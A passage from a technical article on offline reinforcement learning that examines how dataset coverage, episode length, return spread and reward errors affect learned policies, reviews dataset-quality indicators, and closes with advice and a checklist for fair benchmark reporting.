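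Scheduling is also deterministic, so luck doesn't distort the rewards. A random scheduler can reach every stage of a problem, but random behaviour in other tasks may not. In *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, Brunnbauer, Lemmel and colleagues (2024) trained policies for large crowds of identical agents in a grid of four rooms. In one task, the agents started in the upper-left corner and had to spread out evenly within 40 steps. Random agents seldom reached the lower-right room, so the policy trained on their data failed to fill it.

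In a second task, the crowd had to reach a target without too much congestion. Brunnbauer and colleagues (2024) drew 100 datasets of different sizes from expert, intermediate and random runs. Coverage, measured as a share of all possible state-action pairs, correlated strongly with performance. Trajectory quality was a weak predictor except at the extremes. They point out that an agent's return depends on what the rest of the crowd does, so returns earned in different crowds aren't comparable. Larger datasets also tend to cover more pairs, so part of the effect of coverage may come from the amount of data.

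### Long episodes and wrong rewards

In many robot tasks a failure ends the run, so a run's length is a clue to its quality. A learner can use this clue even when the rewards are useless. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies, many of them with deliberately wrong rewards: all zeros, random values between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. In several tasks the policies trained with wrong rewards did better than behavior cloning, and some did better than policies trained with the true rewards.

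Pessimism about whatever lies outside the data makes an offline learner prefer behaviour that keeps it inside the data for a long time. Suppose that every reward is zero, that leaving the data has an estimated value of −100, and that γ = 0.99. A path that leaves the data after 20 steps is worth 0.99²⁰ × −100, or about −82. One that leaves after 200 steps is worth about −13, and one that leaves after 1,000 is worth almost 0. The learner therefore chooses the longest path, even though every path earns zero reward. In hopper, where long runs are also good runs, it learns to stay upright.

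Li and colleagues call this preference a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner can find a nearly optimal policy if the data cover an optimal one and either the rewards are correct or the data are biased in the right direction. BC lacks this long-term preference because it copies each recorded action regardless of whether the run ended soon afterwards.

How a dataset marks the end of a run affects the result. A terminal flag normally sets the value of everything after a fall to zero. With reversed rewards, every further step of hopping has a negative reward, so an early fall would look like the best outcome. Li and colleagues therefore removed the terminal transitions from the hopper and walker2d data when they trained with wrong rewards, so that the learner treated what follows a fall as unknown.

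The 2023 results depended strongly on the data:

- **Strong link between length and return.** On hopper random, hopper medium and walker2d medium, two algorithms with proven pessimism (ATAC and PSPI) generally did well with wrong rewards. In hopper medium the score is almost proportional to the length of the run. IQL and CQL were less reliable, and CQL with wrong rewards failed on almost all the walker2d data.
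- **Varied behaviour.** On hopper and walker2d medium-replay, wrong rewards generally gave worse policies than true ones. These buffers contain many ways to stay within the data, both good and bad, so staying there is not enough.
- **Equal lengths.** On halfcheetah, where all runs are equally long, the algorithms with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the behaviour policy or BC.

Broad coverage therefore helps when the rewards are accurate, as in scheduling, but it also makes the learner more dependent on those rewards. When the rewards are inaccurate, a narrow dataset of safe behaviour can be better.

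Longer episodes can also be worse. On the lava grid, the best run is the shortest one to the exit. If the log stops at the exit without marking it as a terminal state, a pessimistic learner may learn to wander instead. In tests on goal-reaching tasks for a robot arm, Li and colleagues labelled successful runs with a termination signal, which a learner can treat as success that lasts indefinitely. Failed runs timed out after 500 steps. With this labelling, ATAC and PSPI matched or beat BC on most tasks, even with wrong rewards.

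### Checks that tell these cases apart

A practitioner can estimate luck by grouping the runs that one policy or operator made from nearly the same starting state, then comparing the spread within these groups with the spread of the whole dataset. If the standard deviation is 10 within groups and 12 overall, variation within groups makes up 100/144, or 69%, of the total variance. If returns are also normally distributed, a run that scored 30 points above the mean came from a policy and starting state whose expected return is, on average, only about 9 points above the mean. The spread within groups includes the policy's own random choices as well as outside events, so 69% is an upper limit on the share of variance that a learner can't control.

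Plotting returns against the starting state shows whether the best runs began in favourable positions. If they did, and good and poor operators both worked from the full range of starts, advantage weighting is a suitable correction. If each operator had a separate range, skill is confounded with position, and comparing only runs whose starts overlap is safer.

A plot of returns against length has a different shape in each of the cases above. If the points lie along a rising line through zero, the reward per step is roughly constant and the return mainly measures survival. If all runs have the same length, the learner can't use length as a clue and needs accurate rewards. If the line falls, the shortest runs are best, and someone should check how the dataset marks success.

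When returns rise steeply with length, training once more with every reward set to zero shows how much the rewards contributed. Li and colleagues turn this idea into a measure of bias:

bias = J* / (J* − J_worst)

Here J* is the estimated best possible return, and J_worst is the lowest true return among policies trained with zero, random and reversed rewards. If J* is 100, the bias is 5 when J_worst is 80 and 1.25 when J_worst is 20. The bias is infinite if J_worst reaches J*, as it did for ATAC on the hopper and walker2d expert data in 2023. Measuring the bias requires running the policies, so it is only practical with a simulator or a safe way to test them.

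These plots don't show whether the dataset contains alternatives to the actions in its best runs. To check this, van Remmerden and colleagues measured how dense the data was around good trajectories. They took the best of 1,000 schedules that their trained policy built for each problem, used a neural network to convert each step into a list of numbers, and calculated the average distance to the ten nearest steps in each dataset. The distances were 0.033 for dispatching rules, 0.031 for random data, 0.030 for the genetic algorithm and 0.029 for the combined data. So although the random data covered a much wider range, it was about as dense around the good schedules as the other datasets.

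If a new dataset has no trained policy, its highest-return trajectories can serve as the reference for a nearest-neighbour search. The search should exclude steps from the same trajectory, since these would otherwise be the nearest neighbours, and the resulting distances should be compared with those around average trajectories. If the best trajectories have close neighbours from many others, a value-based learner has data it can use to stitch parts of different trajectories together. Otherwise, the dataset contains little evidence about what else could have worked in those situations, and copying the best trajectories is more realistic.

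## Using return diagnostics when evaluating offline methods

A dataset's returns, measured before training, are also useful for judging the learned policy afterwards. The normalised score alone is not enough, because it measures the policy against an outside expert and not against the data used to train it.

### What a normalised score leaves out

Two hopper policies might both score 50, one trained on the half-expert mixture of random and expert steps and the other on D4RL's medium-expert data. The reference levels below are estimates based on the episode counts and RPSVs given earlier.

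| | Half-expert mixture | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean | 2 | 65 |
| Mean of the top decile | 22 | 110 |
| Best trajectory | 100 | 110 or more |
| Policy's score minus the dataset mean | +48 | −15 |
| Policy's score minus the top-decile mean | +28 | −60 |
| Policy's score minus the best trajectory | −50 | −60 or lower |

The policy trained on the half-expert mixture is far better than the typical run in its data, but it closes only half the gap between that run and the best one. The policy trained on the medium-expert data is worse than an average run in its dataset, so its training did harm.

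A single figure can express this as the share of the gap between mean and maximum that the policy closed:

(score − dataset mean) / (dataset maximum − dataset mean)

The figure is 49% for the half-expert mixture and about −33% for the medium-expert data. It becomes erratic when the gap between the average and maximum returns is small. With expert data that average 108 and peak at 112, a good policy scoring 100 gets −200%. A lucky maximum also distorts the figure, so it can supplement the raw reference levels but can't replace them.

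*Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the behaviour policy's average score next to the score of every learned policy. The best action in every state of its environments is known, and a score of 1 means that the policy always takes it. The experimenters lowered the quality of the data by blending the best action with the output of a random network. Each dataset had 50,000 transitions.

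| Noise in the data | Complexity of the best policy | Data average | BC | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | 1.000 | 0.803 | 0.798 |
| High | Low | 0.836 | 0.840 | 0.912 |
| High | High | 0.840 | 0.770 | 0.780 |

BC's score of 0.840 matches the noisy data it copied, but its score of 0.803 is almost 0.2 below the perfect data. The paper suggests that 50,000 transitions were too few to learn such a complex policy. Because the two scores are similar, a reader without the column of data averages would probably blame the noise.

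The mean and maximum episode return of a dataset can also be drawn as horizontal lines on a plot of results, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* did in 2020 for its random lava data. Critic regularised regression, which copies the recorded actions with the best estimated values, scored above the maximum. CQL scored well above the mean but below the maximum.

Some researchers use the dataset's own returns to normalize scores. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, compared ten algorithms on 114 datasets. They set 0 at the return of a random policy and 1 at the mean return of the dataset, which they call expert performance. That label is fair when one strong policy collected the data, but it is misleading for mixed-quality data, where 1 is only the return of the average trajectory. On this scale the two hopper policies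 would score about 25 and 0.77. Scores become very large when a dataset's mean return is close to the random return, and Omi and colleagues left datasets with near-zero rewards out of their analysis.

The reference return also affects their second summary, the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which scores fall short of 1. If a score of 1 represents the average return of a mixed dataset, a policy that only matches that average has a gap of zero, and so does one that earns three times as much.

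### Cal-QL on its own data

In December 2025, Su and colleagues used RPSV to explain why Cal-QL did much worse on a SAC agent's hopper training history than on D4RL's medium data, which have a similar mean return. They compared five datasets in all, on a scale where SAC scores 100 after 1.5 million steps.

| Dataset | Steps | Mean return | RPSV | Cal-QL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC's full training history | 1,000,000 | 49.6 | 1,353 | 54.2 |
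| D4RL hopper medium | 1,000,000 | 50.6 | 92 | 103.0 |
| Runs of the best SAC policy | 200,000 | 122.3 | 8 | 27.8 |
| Runs of the best SAC policy, larger set | 1,000,000 | 103.9 | 379 | 72.5 |
| D4RL hopper expert | 1,000,000 | 125.7 | 11 | 66.6 |

Su and colleagues blame pessimism for Cal-QL's failure to use the few high-return episodes in the training history, following the anchoring argument of Hong and colleagues. Dataset size can't explain the gap between the training history and the medium data, because both contain a million steps. Size does seem to matter for the runs of the best SAC policy, where the score rose from 27.8 to 72.5 with five times as much data. But those two sets differ in more than size. The larger one has a mean return 18 points lower, even though both supposedly came from the same policy.

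It also doesn't fit a simple pattern in which scores fall as RPSV rises, since the larger dataset has 47 times the RPSV and the better score. Sorted by RPSV, the five scores are 27.8, 66.6, 103.0, 72.5 and 54.2. They rise and then fall, but with so few datasets that pattern may not be meaningful.

A more telling result is that IQL scored 108.4 when Su and colleagues trained it on the same kind of history. They had picked its best checkpoint by running policies in the simulator, but without that selection, and on a million steps of history, it still scored 80.7. The good episodes were therefore usable, and the problem was how Cal-QL responded to this dataset. Anchoring is still a plausible reason, as is the fact that the history mixes the actions of a constantly changing agent, whereas a single policy produced the medium data. The D4RL scores also come from the original Cal-QL paper and lack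 standard errors.

Two further experiments would help identify the cause. One would train Cal-QL on the history with return weighting, to weaken any anchoring. The other would train it on a subset of the history whose return histogram matches that of the medium data, and separately on a random subset of equal size. If Cal-QL did much better on the matched subset, the spread of returns would be the likely cause. If it did equally badly on both, the cause would lie in the states and actions.

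### Predicting performance before training

A company may have logs from dozens of machines and the staff to work on only a few of them. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2021), in *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two cheap indicators for choosing among them. The estimated relative return improvement (ERI) measures the return gap:

ERI = (maximum return − mean return) / mean return

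The estimated action stochasticity (EAS) measures exploration. A small network learns to predict the recorded action in each state as a bell curve, and EAS is the average width of that curve over the dataset. A combined indicator, COI, adds the EAS ranking to twice the ERI ranking.

The indicators were tested in 2021 on 28 datasets, 16 from a simulated industrial control task and 12 from hopper, halfcheetah and walker2d. The table gives Spearman correlations between the indicators and the relative gain that published algorithms had achieved, defined as (policy's return − mean return) / mean return.

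| Indicator | Industrial task | Three robots |
|---|---|---|
| ERI | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| EAS | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| COI | 0.75 | 0.85 |

EAS did poorly on the industrial task because of five datasets from a very bad controller. Random actions were better than that controller, so adding more random actions raised the dataset's mean return and left less room for improvement. Without those five datasets, the correlation for EAS was 0.83. COI was good enough for rough sorting, since it put 12 of the 14 datasets with above-median gains in the upper half of its ranking. Swazinna and colleagues also measured how much of the state space the data covered, but found no correlation with performance.

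The result for ERI is weaker than it looks, because ERI and the target both divide by the dataset's mean return. Suppose two datasets each have a best run that earns 100, and an algorithm earns 50 on both. If their mean returns are 10 and 40, ERI is 9 and 1.5, and the relative gains are 4 and 0.25. ERI ranks the gains correctly, but only because of the shared denominator, and it does not show that the two policies are equally good.

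ERI also depends on where zero is set on the return scale. Adding 10 to every return in the first dataset halves its ERI to 4.5. Swazinna and colleagues had to choose such an offset for tasks with negative returns. No indicator of this kind can predict whether a particular algorithm will fail. On halfcheetah medium-expert, CQL's published result was below the dataset mean, although imitating the better half of the data would have gained 50%.

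Asadulaev and colleagues proposed a more elaborate measure in October 2025. Their Bellman–Wasserstein distance (BWD) compares the recorded actions with random ones by means of optimal transport, a way of finding the cheapest matching between two distributions. The calculation has three steps:

1. Train a value network Q on the dataset, always using the next recorded action in the target, so that it estimates the behaviour policy's values.
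2. For recorded states, sample random actions a′ and set the cost of matching one with the recorded action a at c = Q(s, a′) − ‖a′ − a‖².
3. Train two further networks, g and f, to maximise E[g(s, a)] + E[f(s, a′)] − ε·E[exp((g(s, a) + f(s, a′) − c)/ε)], where ε controls the smoothing. The value reached is the BWD, and a larger value should mean better data.

This takes about ten minutes on an old graphics card, roughly a tenth of the time needed to train a policy. Asadulaev and colleagues compared BWD with the average score of seven offline algorithms, including BC, and found that it correlated with that average better than the alternatives they tried. Their published values for five D4RL datasets per robot make it possible to calculate how large the advantage is over the simplest alternative, the mean reward per step:

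| Pearson correlation with the average score | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWD | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Mean reward per step | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

One line of code does almost as well as three neural networks, possibly because of the cost function. The average of Q(s, a′) stays the same however the method matches the actions, so the matching affects only the squared distance. These robots have three or six action components between −1 and 1, so that distance is at most about 24, while BWD ranges from 0 to 1,186 on halfcheetah. Most of BWD's variation must therefore come from the value estimates, which rise with the rewards in the data.

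Correlations this high are also easy to get from five datasets that range from random to expert. Without the random dataset, the hopper correlations fall to 0.72 for BWD and 0.60 for mean reward. Both measures also rank hopper medium above medium-replay, although the seven algorithms averaged 62.2 on medium and 75.9 on medium-replay. They therefore misrank a mixed-quality dataset, the kind for which a prediction would be most useful.

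BWD is used to predict the final score and ERI the improvement, so a dataset can have a high BWD and a low ERI. This happens with expert data, because algorithms trained on them score well but there is little left to gain. BWD is therefore more useful to a team that wants the best possible controller, and ERI to one that must justify the cost of a project.

The evidence for both measures comes from a handful of simulated tasks, and datasets from the same robot are hardly independent tests. Results may also not carry over to other sources of data. In 2026, Omi and colleagues ranked algorithms separately on human, scripted, cloned and other kinds of data. The rankings had an average Kendall correlation of about 0.17, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. The average was about 0.26 for randomly chosen groups of the same sizes.

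### Designing a fair comparison

Testing a claim about mixed-quality data requires at least one sweep over the mixing ratio, and preferably two. The usual sweep fixes the dataset size, say at a million steps, so the number of good steps changes along with their share. A second sweep separates these effects by keeping 100,000 good steps and adding none, 100,000, 900,000 or 9.9 million poor ones. If scores fall as poor steps are added, the added poor steps are causing the drop.

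The description of a mixed dataset should identify the policies that generated it. *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets with Low Stochasticity* (2026) used mixtures of two, four and ten policies and gave the performance level of each policy. The four-policy mixture, for example, combines an expert with policies at 60%, 30% and 10% of expert performance. If the description also gives each policy's share of the steps and of the episodes, a reader can reconstruct the return distribution.

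Every new sampling scheme should be compared with uniform sampling on the same learner, and every new algorithm with filtered BC at several cut-offs. Filtered BC is a stronger baseline than older results suggest. When Omi and colleagues tuned its cut-off along with its other settings, it ranked first on their Atari datasets and ordinary BC ranked second, ahead of CQL, DT and BCQ. If a complicated method beats BC but not filtered BC, its advantage probably comes from discarding low-return trajectories.

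Tuning deserves as much care as the choice of baselines. For 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset in the 2026 study, scores varied more between settings than between random seeds. In continuous control, most of the improvement came within 25 to 50 trials per method, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to stabilize. This tuning relied on running policies in the simulator, so the scores are optimistic for anyone who can't do that. Scores are also optimistic when checkpoints are chosen in the simulator. In Su and colleagues' hopper experiments, IQL scored 111.7 when they chose the checkpoint that way and 80.7 when they didn't, with the same total budget of steps.

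Several seeds are still necessary, because a single run can collapse. Omi and colleagues summarise scores with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. With eight seeds scoring 2, 70, 72, 74, 75, 76, 78 and 80, the ordinary mean is 65.9 and the interquartile mean is 74.3. The interquartile mean describes a typical run better, but it would be the same if the second-worst seed had also collapsed, so someone who will deploy one policy needs to see the worst seeds as well.

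The wrong algorithm can also come first when a benchmark is small. Omi and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets of each of several sizes from their 57 continuous-control datasets. With 12 datasets, the number of continuous-control datasets in DT's original evaluation, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both summaries in 23.8% of subsets. With 20 datasets, this happened in 15.5%. By searching through the subsets, they also found one containing ten datasets on which DT clearly came first, and one containing twelve on which BCQ did. Fixing the list of datasets before seeing any results prevents this kind of selection.

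### How the subsets were drawn

Researchers often train a method on a fraction of a dataset to show that it needs little data, so the rule for choosing that fraction is part of the experiment. *Value Forcing* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a value-based method and tested it on 20 navigation and manipulation tasks from OGBench. The full datasets hold 100 million transitions each, and the smaller versions keep 10%, 25% or 50% of the trajectories. The method had a higher success rate than its direct competitors at 10% and 25%, and its success rate fell little as the data shrank.

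The researchers sampled these trajectories without replacement, with probabilities from a softmax over the trajectories' mean rewards, which is the exponential rule of return weighting. They drew one subset for each of four seeds, and they describe the procedure clearly except for the temperature.

The temperature strongly affects the share of good trajectories in the subset. In a dataset where 10% of the trajectories have a mean reward of 1 and the rest have 0, a uniform draw of one trajectory in ten would again contain about 10% good ones. The softmax rule gives about 22% at a temperature of 1 and more than 99% at 0.1. The subset is then smaller than the full dataset but of higher quality, which can hide the effect of having less data.

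The comparison between methods is still fair because they all used the same selection rule. The small decline from 100% to 10% is less informative, since it doesn't show how well the method would work if a company had collected only a tenth as many logs. Testing a uniformly sampled subset of one of the same sizes would show the difference, and a return histogram for each subset would show how far the rule had shifted the data.

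### A reporting checklist

Most of these items take a line in a table or an appendix.

| What to report | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| Dataset version, with its number of steps and episodes | Comparing scores from datasets that share only a name |
| Whether mixing percentages count steps or episodes | Reading "50% expert" as half the runs when it is 2% of them |
| Raw returns and both reference values | Comparing scores that rest on different experts |
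| Dataset mean, top-decile mean and maximum beside each score | Presenting a policy worse than its own data as a success |
| The highest returns, after someone has checked the recordings | Setting a target from a logging error or a lucky run |
| Return histogram, RPSV and a measure of coverage | Blaming the mean return for an effect of spread or coverage |
| The same learner with uniform sampling | Crediting new weights with the learner's own performance |
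| Filtered BC at several cut-offs | Crediting an algorithm with the benefit of discarding poor runs |
| Tuning trials per method, and any use of the simulator | Mistaking better tuning for a better method |
| Final-checkpoint scores | Reporting a peak that nobody could have identified offline |
| Number of seeds, a robust average and the worst seed | Relying on a lucky run or hiding a collapse |
| Results for every dataset on a list fixed in advance | Choosing the benchmark that favours one method |
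| Sampling rule, temperature and returns of every subset | Mistaking better data for less data |
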